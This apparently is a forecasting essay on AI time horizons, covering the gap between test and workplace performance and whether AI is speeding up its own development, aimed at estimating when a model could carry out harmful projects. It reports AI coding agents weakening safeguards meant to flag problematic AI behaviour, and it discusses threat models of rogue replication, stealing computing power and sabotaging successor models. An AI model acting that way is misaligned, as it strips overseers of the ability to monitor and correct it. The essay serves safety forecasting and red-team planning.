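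The pilot used one task with an easily measured result, so it doesn't show how well people can make up for a model's weak judgement about what to research. METR expects that as models improve and need fewer interventions, they will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more work. Halving the number of interventions might therefore save much less than half of the human time.

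Employees give this help only for work they want done. They will tell a model which experiment looks promising, but they won't knowingly help it escape or sabotage its successor. A model might get advice under a false pretext, but each question could make someone suspicious. Weak judgement should therefore delay a model's secret projects more than research that people supervise.

### Will weak judgement last?

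The case for a lasting bottleneck begins with how AI companies train their models. Reinforcement learning requires a signal of success. Mathematics and programming provide millions of easily obtained signals, but a research strategy might provide one after six months, and it would partly reflect luck and other people's work. METR points out that any task a program can grade can also become a training task. Models may therefore improve fastest at the work that evaluators find easiest to measure, and the headline trend would then be weak evidence of progress on other work.

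Some evidence fits this view. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. It also reports that OpenAI's models do worse on work that OpenAI employees assign than on METR's original tasks. As of late 2025, METR had no tasks in which a model worked back and forth with a human, so its tests left out the judgement this requires, although most projects that take people months involve collaboration.

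Weak judgement can persist for a while and still be temporary. Opus 5.5's grade for designing evaluations suggests that judgement is improving, though from a low level. Companies could train on human ratings of plans, or use a strong model to grade another model's work. They could also break a long project into smaller predictions that they can check sooner. These methods might teach a model to impress its graders rather than judge well, but they could close part of the gap without working perfectly.

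Two grades a year apart can't settle the matter, because they show that models crossed a threshold but not how far apart the grades are or whether the next improvement will be as easy. Matt Putz, a researcher on METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish. Developer A will have to plan before it has a good trend line for judgement.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the frontier horizon is 40 hours in software and 75 minutes in judgement, which is five doublings behind. The harmful project needs a work-month horizon in both. If the software horizon doubles every 3.6 months from November 2026, it will reach a work-month in July 2027. Judgement will take longer, so the forecast date depends on when judgement reaches a work-month.

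| What happens to judgement | Its doubling time | When the project becomes possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training closes the gap | 2 months | January 2028 |
| It stays five doublings behind | 3.6 months | Around the start of 2029 |
| It falls further behind | 7 months | Around the start of 2031 |

A constant lag of judgement behind software works like a level error and adds 18 months to the software date. If judgement improves more slowly than software, the lag grows over time and works like a slope error instead.

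The project might also need less judgement than the forecaster thinks. Stealing computing power, for example, could consist mostly of technical steps that give quick feedback, such as trying a password. Developer A's red team should look for routes like this because they are the most likely to become feasible early.

For the same reason, even a strong belief in a lasting bottleneck should have only a modest effect on the early tail. Suppose Developer A's original distribution describes when the harm would occur if judgement doesn't matter, and the company thinks there is a 75% chance that weak judgement will block the harm until after 2040 and a 25% chance that judgement won't matter. The median moves beyond 2040, but the 5th percentile moves only from August 2027 to May 2028. The new 5th percentile is the 20th percentile of the original distribution, because 20% of 25% is 5%.

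## Converting test results into real-world ability

Models succeed less often in a workplace than in a test, even at the kinds of work they do best. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* partly because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. A horizon in hours is easier to interpret than a benchmark score, but METR still measures it on test tasks. If Developer A's best model has a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks and a two-hour horizon on the company's own projects, the forecast depends heavily on whether the harmful project is more like METR's tasks or the company's projects.

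### What a test leaves out

A test designer has to give the model everything it needs. A test might ask a model to make a program run twice as fast, and supply the program, some data and a way to time it. A researcher at work is more likely to ask why last night's training run went wrong, and the answer could depend on a setting that a colleague changed and mentioned only in conversation. An employee would know whom to ask, while the model may not detect that anything is missing. Researchers also change their minds about what they want once they see a first result, which a test with a fixed answer doesn't allow for.

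An automatic grader can check only what someone has turned into a program. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when the scoring considers the work as a whole. In open-source software, maintainers make that judgement when they decide which changes go into a shared project. SWE-bench, a popular benchmark, takes real problems from such projects and passes a model's change if the project's tests succeed. In work listed in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR found that maintainers would reject many of the changes that pass. A change can pass every test and still be hard to read, duplicate existing code or break something that nobody tested.

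How much this kind of failure shortens a time horizon depends on the success rate that defines the horizon. Suppose maintainers accept three-quarters of the changes that pass the tests, however long the task. The acceptance rate can then never exceed 75%, so the model has no 80% horizon. To reach 50% acceptance, the model must pass 67% of the time, which cuts the 50% horizon to between a third and a half of its former length on the two curves for Claude Opus 4.6. The failure may also be easy to fix, since human contributors can usually revise a rejected change and a model could do the same.

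AI companies widen the gap between test scores and real-world ability by training models on tasks that a program can grade. Hong, Burnham and Bye, of the research group Epoch AI, compare this to teaching to the test. They add that benchmark designers often choose tasks to separate new models from old ones, so a high score may mean only that a model outperforms its predecessors.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) tested models on Epoch's own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and graders held their work to the standard they would expect of a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. In February, Anson Ho of Epoch had tried to hand his own tasks to AI, and it failed every one. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the newer test gives partial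 credit. A research plan that meets two-thirds of the requirements could save an employee an afternoon, but a model working alone would have to meet the remaining third as well.

### OpenAI's records of delegated research

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on what agents do at work. Its method, as OpenAI explained it in September, uses an AI agent to review the tasks that researchers gave to coding agents and classify each as a success or a failure. The company left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and grouped the rest by how long a human would probably have taken. On November 18, OpenAI published new results using an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents finished without human intervention:

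| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's logistic curve can turn these percentages into rough time horizons. Placing each band at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. This is a doubling time of about five months, somewhat slower than the 3.6 months on METR's tests. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16.

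The 80% figures are fragile because they come from extending the curve far below two hours. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would hardly have changed.

The average also covers kinds of work with very different success rates. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. An agent monitoring a run can look for familiar warning signs, while serving code probably has to fit a large existing system, where a small misunderstanding can ruin otherwise good work.

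Researchers also changed what they delegated, so OpenAI cautioned that its figures don't isolate changes in ability. For example, a hypothetical company might delegate only serving code in March, but by October monitoring makes up 39% of its delegated tasks and serving code the rest. If agents succeed at 25% of serving code tasks and 79% of monitoring tasks throughout, the overall success rate rises from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

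The table could instead understate the agents' improvement if the tasks within each band became harder. In its September report, OpenAI found that researchers were delegating more long and high-level tasks, and that monitoring had grown notably. The available figures don't separate these effects. OpenAI could separate them by keeping a fixed set of past tasks and having each new model attempt all of them.

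Interventions make the comparison with METR's tests harder still. A researcher may interrupt an agent because it is slow or because the researcher has a better idea. The task then doesn't count as finished without help, even if the agent would have succeeded alone. In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved an intervention. If that was still true in October, the success rate including tasks finished with help was above 70%. Forecasts of supervised research should use that rate, while forecasts of rogue replication should use the lower rate for tasks finished without help.

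METR had a similar selection problem when measuring how much AI speeds up software developers. In a randomised trial, early-2025 models slowed experienced open-source developers down, although such models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, already had a time horizon of about an hour. In a follow-up, METR found that newer models probably made developers materially faster, but it no longer trusted its estimate of how much. Some developers refused to take part, or kept tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help with them. Others ran several agents at once, so the time they took on one task no longer measured their output.

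Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for half of their tasks and doesn't speed up the rest, which makes the developer 33% faster overall. If the developer keeps two-thirds of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the study, the measured gain is only 14%. METR's trial and OpenAI's records both depend on what people choose to hand over. METR knows this choice made its estimate too low, but the direction of the error in OpenAI's trend is unclear.

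### Testing the 33-fold gap

The largest published estimate of the gap between AI's performance on tests and at work comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the writer Ramez Naam. Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into 80% time horizons on METR's scale, then compared these with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. For matching models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's, which comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The original *AI 2027* scenario was further off, by factors of 111 and 114.

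Naam also estimated that the best model on September 1 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. That puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. OpenAI's figure is close to the 16 minutes that the two bands in its table imply. Because the two companies' figures are similar, a mistake at either one is less likely to explain the gap, although both sets of data could share a bias if they depend on what employees delegate.

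Naam argues that the gap is also growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the test trend or *AI 2027* predicted. If that is right, a forecaster who corrects only for today's gap will still predict too early a date.

Naam lists three objections: the index may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the delegated tasks may be impossible.

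Measurement error in Epoch AI's index has a fairly small effect on converted horizons. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If horizons double every 3.6 months, one doubling corresponds to about four points. The 90% confidence interval for OpenAI's o3 is about three points wide, so an error of that size would change a converted horizon by less than a factor of two. The conversion is riskier for the strongest models, because until November METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours to check it against.

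The gap can also be estimated without the index. GPT-6 Astra reportedly has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks, and the two curves for Opus 4.6 would put Astra's 80% horizon between 4 and 9 hours. Naam's 33-fold ratio implies 6.6 hours for OpenAI's models, in the middle of that range. If Astra is typical of the models in OpenAI's data, the gap is between 20-fold and 43-fold.

A lead by Anthropic would matter more for the 133-fold figure, which compares the best model anywhere with work at a company that may not have been using it. Matching the model to the company reduces the figure by a factor of four. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, so nobody can calculate its gap. It estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of its AI research work by August, up from less than 1% six months earlier, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of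 tasks* (2026). But "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. A forecast for OpenAI can use OpenAI's data, while one for the whole industry should allow for a smaller gap at Anthropic.

Impossible tasks could account for much of the gap. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault in a system it can't reach, or to find an effect that isn't in the data, and the agent will fail however capable it is. METR tries to use tasks that a person can complete, so its tests should contain fewer impossible ones.

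Suppose 15% of OpenAI's delegated tasks are impossible. An 80% success rate on 12-minute tasks then means 94% on the possible ones. A curve fitted through that point and October's result for two-to-four-hour tasks, adjusted the same way, gives an 80% horizon of 49 minutes on possible tasks. This shrinks the 33-fold gap to eightfold. If 20% or more of the tasks were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon on them, and comparing the two horizons would be meaningless.

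The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to this. In October it was about 2.2 hours, an 18-fold gap from Astra's 40 hours. Assuming 15% of the tasks are impossible raises it to about 3.4 hours and narrows the gap to 12-fold. A forecaster comparing tests with work should therefore start with the 50% horizon, even if the harmful project eventually requires higher reliability.

The two sets of hours may also refer to different people. METR times skilled outsiders who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code, a task that takes them two hours might take one of METR's outsiders much longer. If outsiders took 2.3 times as long, which is the usual spread in speed between individuals, the gaps after allowing for impossible tasks would fall to about 3.5-fold at 80% and fivefold at 50%.

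Naam is right that test horizons badly overstate how long a task OpenAI's agents can reliably finish alone. But the share of impossible tasks and the meaning of an hour are both uncertain, so the true difference in ability could be anywhere from about 3-fold to 30-fold. Even a threefold error would shift a forecast by more than five months at the faster pace.

The evidence that the gap is widening is weaker. The test trend predicts only a little over one doubling from June to October, and the two-point change in a success rate described above was worth about half a doubling. The gap would grow if the share of impossible tasks rose, but not if it stayed constant. The share could rise if researchers gave agents more ambitious work. At 50% success, OpenAI's figures from March to October imply a doubling time of about five months, which is longer than the test trend's but within the range of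 three to seven months that Developer A was already using.

### From a gap to a delay

If real-world horizons stay a constant factor behind test horizons, the gap acts like a level error and delays the forecast date by a fixed amount. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 33 (five doublings) adds 18 months, and a factor of 3.5 (1.8 doublings) adds six and a half months. At seven months per doubling, the delays would be 35 months and 13 months.

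A widening gap between test results and real-world ability affects the forecast like a slope error, because real-world ability is growing more slowly than test results. The table below shows when a model would have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a work-month (167 hours). The forecast in the first row starts from METR's update of November 20, and the others start from OpenAI's results for October.

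| Assumption | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test results apply directly | 40 hours | 3.6 months | July 2027 |
| Real work stays 18-fold behind | 2.2 hours | 3.6 months | August 2028 |
| Real work falls further behind | 2.2 hours | 5 months | May 2029 |

The correction is therefore between one and two years for ordinary research projects. It may be smaller for harmful ones, because several obstacles in office work come from having to satisfy someone else. A model trying to copy itself to outside computers doesn't have to work out what a researcher meant, and no maintainer will reject its code for poor style. It can also choose the tasks it is best at instead of having to attempt whatever a user assigns.

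Other obstacles would be worse for a rogue model than for one doing office work. It would face unfamiliar systems and people trying to stop it, and it might lose everything through one mistake that a researcher would have corrected in an office. Nobody has measured whether these difficulties outweigh the advantages of operating outside an office, so OpenAI's 18-fold gap could be too large or too small a correction for rogue replication.

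Test results might need hardly any correction when used to predict short sabotage attempts. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in an October 20 incident report that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. The company's agents finished only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. But damaging a safeguard can take a single change to a file, so a low success rate on long tasks is poor evidence that a model can't do it.

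Models have also done much better on some real projects than their horizons implied. By March, for example, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler. More recently, on October 6, OpenAI released new mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day after a sign error undermined an argument, and revised fourteen others. Even with these mistakes, research mathematics is well beyond what a two-hour horizon would suggest.

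Like the tasks in METR's tests, these projects give clear feedback. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, and test programs can check a compiler, so the model can keep trying until it gets the right answer. The gap between test results and real-world ability seems to come more from the lack of such feedback in real projects than from their length.

OpenAI's researchers gave a similarly mixed account of their agents. They complained of "AI slop" and criticised the agents' judgement about research, which fits METR's findings on tasks that need judgement. Yet in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff to have frontier agents for three months. In September, OpenAI also said staff had found agents very good at fixing problems with its research infrastructure. Attendance at several teams' office hours for such problems had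 fallen this year, and one team had stopped holding them to work on other improvements.

The agents' contribution to new ideas may be changing too. Researchers credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. Such interviews can't measure how much Codex contributed, but they are a reason not to assume that this advantage will last.

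Developer A can measure its own gap instead of borrowing OpenAI's. It could choose 100 real tasks from its past projects, excluding any that turned out to be impossible, and record how long its engineers took. Each new model would attempt the same 100 tasks without help, and people would judge the results. A success rate of 46% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 56%, which is precise enough to detect a doubling like the one OpenAI reported.

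To keep the comparison fair, the company should stop its models from training on these tasks or looking up the old solutions. It should also give them the same access to documents and messages that an employee would have had. If the models succeed much more often with better access, much of the gap came from missing context, which the company could supply in a week by connecting its agents to more of its internal systems.

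The tasks should resemble the harmful project as closely as safety allows. For rogue replication, they might include setting up servers on an unfamiliar service or recovering a system after a colleague has deliberately broken it. If the model does about as well on these tasks as on METR's tests, Developer A should not add a delay for real-world difficulty, even if the model writes serving code poorly.

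## Allowing for the pace to change

Most of the dates so far assume that the time horizon keeps doubling at the same pace, but that pace has changed before. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. A forecast that runs to 2028 or beyond has to allow for another change. Growth could speed up if each doubling becomes easier than the last or if AI does more of the research, and it could slow if computing power becomes scarce.

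### A curve that bends

An AI that could do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon, because no task would be too long for it. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially, as METR points out. Each doubling would then take less time than the one before.

Doublings may get easier because the skills for long projects overlap. Someone who can run a one-year project has probably already learned most of what a two-year project requires. But we can't tell from this when growth would speed up, and the horizon could keep doubling at a steady pace until it had passed every target that Developer A cares about. Doublings could also get harder for a while, since long projects give a model fewer successes and failures to learn from.

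The AI Futures Project's forecasting model allows for a changing pace through a parameter called the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor". METR reports that changing this parameter alone can move the forecast date of the first Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff, anywhere between 2028 and 2050. There is little data for setting the parameter's value.

A simplified version shows why it matters so much. Let D be the length of the next doubling, and suppose each doubling takes r times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

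D × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

Suppose the first doubling of the horizon takes time D, and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before. If r is less than 1, the horizon becomes infinite after D/(1 − r). If D is 3.6 months and r is 0.9, that happens after 36 months. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon.

| Target | Doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% longer |
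| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work-month | 2.1 | 7.0 months | 7.4 months | 7.8 months |
| Work-year | 5.6 | 16 months | 20 months | 26 months |
| 125 work-years | 12.6 | 26 months | 45 months | 84 months |

The shape of the curve affects the forecast for work-month tasks less than a small error in measuring today's models does, but it changes the wait for 125-work-year tasks by almost five years. Developer A guessed that its 30-day survival test involves about 100 hours of skilled work, so a bend in the curve should matter much less for its forecast than for a forecast of an Automated Coder.

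Past measurements can't settle the shape. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four kinds of curve to METR's results for models up to GPT-5.2 and found that all four fitted about equally well. These are the dates at which they reach two targets with 50% success, with 95% credible intervals:

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady doubling | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
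| Quadratic (faster than exponential) | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law (can bend either way) | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating (levels off) | Almost never | Almost never |

The power law could bend upwards or downwards, and it bent upwards when fitted to the data. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. The estimate of that date hardly differed from the one implied by Moss's starting assumptions, so the data contained almost no information about it.

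METR's Thomas Kwa replied that the other curves would probably fit badly if Moss included models going back to 2019, and guessed that steady doubling and a slightly upward-bending power law would fit best over the whole period. When Moss added the older models, the four curves still fitted about equally well, but all of them fitted poorly around 2024, where the data has a visible kink.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether progress has sped up. It compares eight curves on four measures of ability, fitting each curve to early data and checking how well it predicts the results of later models. Three of the measures, including METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of faster progress since 2023. The best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for all other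 models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Several smooth curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate.

The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML machine learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their training on that kind of work. But there was only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

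A sudden break and a gradual bend look alike in past data but lead to different forecasts. After a break, the horizon doubles at a new steady pace until something else changes, while on a bending curve the doubling keeps getting faster. To choose between them, a forecaster has to look at what is causing progress.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

An AI that helps build its successors could raise the pace once, for example through a single improvement in coding tools, or keep raising it if every new model helps more than the last. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026.

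Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed around fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, the computing power used to train models, staff numbers and the use of AI. The main published measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

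METR's judgement is less precise than that interval. It considers a factor of about two likely for well-specified tasks but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Reasonable analyses of the scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The benchmarks are also running out of questions that the best models fail. For a forecast, the range of 1.3 to 3 is more useful than the confidence interval because it allows for some of these problems.

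METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

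Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted key evidence, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even that evidence was not decisive. Anthropic did not pay for the work but provided free use of its models. One METR employee on the project had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

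### One big model, or a faster trend?

Anthropic's Mythos models are a possible alternative explanation. They belong to a larger and more capable tier than its Opus models, so their arrival could have raised the scores once without speeding up later progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the first Mythos model, suggests that the jump may be temporary if the model used more training compute than the trend implied. Later models would then return to a slower pace, though perhaps not as slow as the old one.

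Mowshowitz thinks this is a valid reading of the public models alone, but that the unreleased models rule it out. The unreleased models' scores continue the faster rise, and including them raised an earlier estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR's statement about training compute is also evidence against this reading, unless METR meant only growth after the jump.

A jump and a faster trend could both be real. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a new slope, and the data fit well when the new slope is 1.63 times the old one. The factor is 1.69 if the new slope starts ten weeks after an early version of the first Mythos model became available. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently reached double the old rate.

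Choosing between 1.63 and 1.9 affects the forecast less than deciding whether the slope changed at all. Suppose the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months before the acceleration. Going from 40 hours to a work-year would take 20 months at that pace, 12.5 months at 1.63 times the pace, and just under 11 months at 1.9 times. Compared with the 1.9 estimate, allowing for a jump delays the date by less than two months, while assuming the slope didn't change delays it by more than nine.

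A harder objection is that coding agents may not have caused the speedup. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. The 2024 change coincided with reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, when coding agents were still too weak to have caused it. Anthropic may have made the same improvement a year later. If so, the industry's frontier sped up once rather than twice, and Anthropic took over the lead from OpenAI.

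METR's account is partly compatible with this, because METR allows for other causes in late 2025 and credits AI mainly with keeping the pace high since then. The material Anthropic removed includes the evidence for that second claim. Future data could help separate the two explanations. A late switch to reinforcement learning should leave Anthropic's models improving at a new steady pace. If AI assistance is the main cause, the pace should rise again as the assistants get better, and OpenAI should have a second acceleration of its own.

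### How much help would be needed?

By Cotra's (2026) reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR's finding implies a very large increase in what Anthropic's researchers can do. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A model's ability depends on how much computing power goes into training and how efficiently the training uses it. Researchers improve only the efficiency. In the earlier example from Anthropic's policy, both triple in a normal year, so doubling the pace means a combined gain of 81-fold instead of ninefold. If computing power still only triples, efficiency has to improve 27-fold, or three triplings in one year instead of one.

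Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that their labour and their experiments matter equally, so that progress in efficiency is proportional to

√(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same experiments, researchers working nine times as fast would make efficiency improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for efficiency, which requires four to nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the labour multiple needed may now be around ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

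If a better model raises that figure, the next model will arrive sooner and raise it again. Cotra warns that naively extrapolating this loop leads to a forecast of superintelligence within a year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption that compute for experiments stayed the same. When AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. METR's statement about training compute doesn't rule this out, since experiments use a separate share of a company's chips. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling progress through labour alone would take 3.5 times as much labour. If experimental compute also doubles, doubling labour is enough. The paper concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

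It's debatable whether this means AI deserves less credit, since the company may have bought the extra computing power because AI made it more useful. But the distinction matters for the forecast because AI labour can grow as quickly as models improve and companies can run more copies of them, whereas running more experiments requires making more chips. If Tadepalli is right, the loop that worries Cotra is weaker and depends more on the supply of chips.

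### Evidence from Google DeepMind and OpenAI

If AI assistance has become powerful enough to double the pace of progress, it should have a similar effect at other leading companies. Google DeepMind reported no such speedup in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but an internal measure of AI ability had kept rising at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the unusually good score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment.

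The News International reported in November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a leader at Google DeepMind, had since called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements could be true. The effect may have grown after October, or AI may have contributed a lot but only made up for ideas getting harder to find. An interview is also weaker evidence than a measured trend. The evidence from Google DeepMind therefore gives a forecaster some reason to doubt that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

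OpenAI's evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. The company published its results in November to promote them as a shared measure for safety standards, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same hidden sample of the company's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of text grew by 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

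This could be the second acceleration that AI assistance should cause at OpenAI, but *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. It argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once OpenAI fixed the problem, it could apply the accumulated research all at once and draw on computing power it hadn't been able to use. The change in the trend coincides with a model that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as the product of two years of research. If this explanation is right, the rapid fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has caught up.

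It's difficult to use the old trend to test whether a two-year backlog explains the new rate. Nine months at the new rate lowers loss by as much as five years at the old rate, which seems far too much for a two-year backlog, but the old rate would be too low if it came from a company whose larger training runs kept failing.

Pretraining loss is also an incomplete guide to what a finished model can do. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted the same limitation.

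In 2026, OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but two broader measures of ability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR that might explain the gap. Models may differ in how well they use many pieces of output, such as a long chain of reasoning, which a test of predicting text would not measure. Until someone tests this hypothesis, a sevenfold change in loss is not a reason to forecast that time horizons will grow seven times as fast.

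METR's time horizons don't yet show that the pace of progress has doubled across the industry. Its November update gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is no shorter than its earlier estimates of 89 and 109 days for the period since 2024. The tasks changed again between these estimates, so a moderate acceleration could have gone undetected. It would still be a mistake to divide 3.6 months by 1.9 to get today's doubling time. A forecaster could reasonably believe that Anthropic has sped up a lot while treating faster growth in the frontier time horizon as something that may happen in 2027.

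### If computing power grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ask what would happen if companies couldn't keep increasing their computing power at the usual rate. In their model, a time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, A:

Y = F(A × C)

Better algorithms come from experiments, which use computing power E:

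dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ determines how much extra experiments help, and β how much harder new ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. For that rate to stay constant, E^λ and A^β must grow equally fast, so algorithms end up growing at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If the growth rate of experimental compute halves, the rate of algorithmic progress eventually halves too.

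Time horizons and computing power both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Given the model's other assumptions, this implies that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

These are growth rates on a logarithmic scale, so if computing power had been quadrupling every year and now only doubles, its growth rate has halved. The horizon's doubling time then doubles, for example from 3.6 months to 7.2 months.

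To check the model, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each containing models of different sizes trained with much the same algorithms. The model predicts that horizons should rise with training compute at the same rate in both families. A single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each AI model had used its training compute. But horizons levelled off somewhat for the largest AI models, and other theories could predict the same pattern. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive.

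They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which computing power grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. On this forecast, the 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend suggests. The delay is longer for the 80% horizon, at seven years, because it has further to go, so more of its progress comes after the slowdown begins.

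Those delays depend on how far models get before 2028, and models are ahead of the old seven-month trend. At the faster pace, the 50% horizon reaches a work-month in July 2027, before growth in computing power slows. GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is probably between four and nine hours, and from there the 80% horizon would reach a work-month in the first half of 2028. A slowdown starting that year might delay this by months, but not by seven years. The delay would still be long for a distant target such as 125 work-years.

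The model also leaves out the process that METR was studying at Anthropic. Its equation for algorithmic progress includes experimental compute but no researchers, human or AI, so a million extra AI researchers would make no difference. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves the software behind AI faster and faster without needing more chips.

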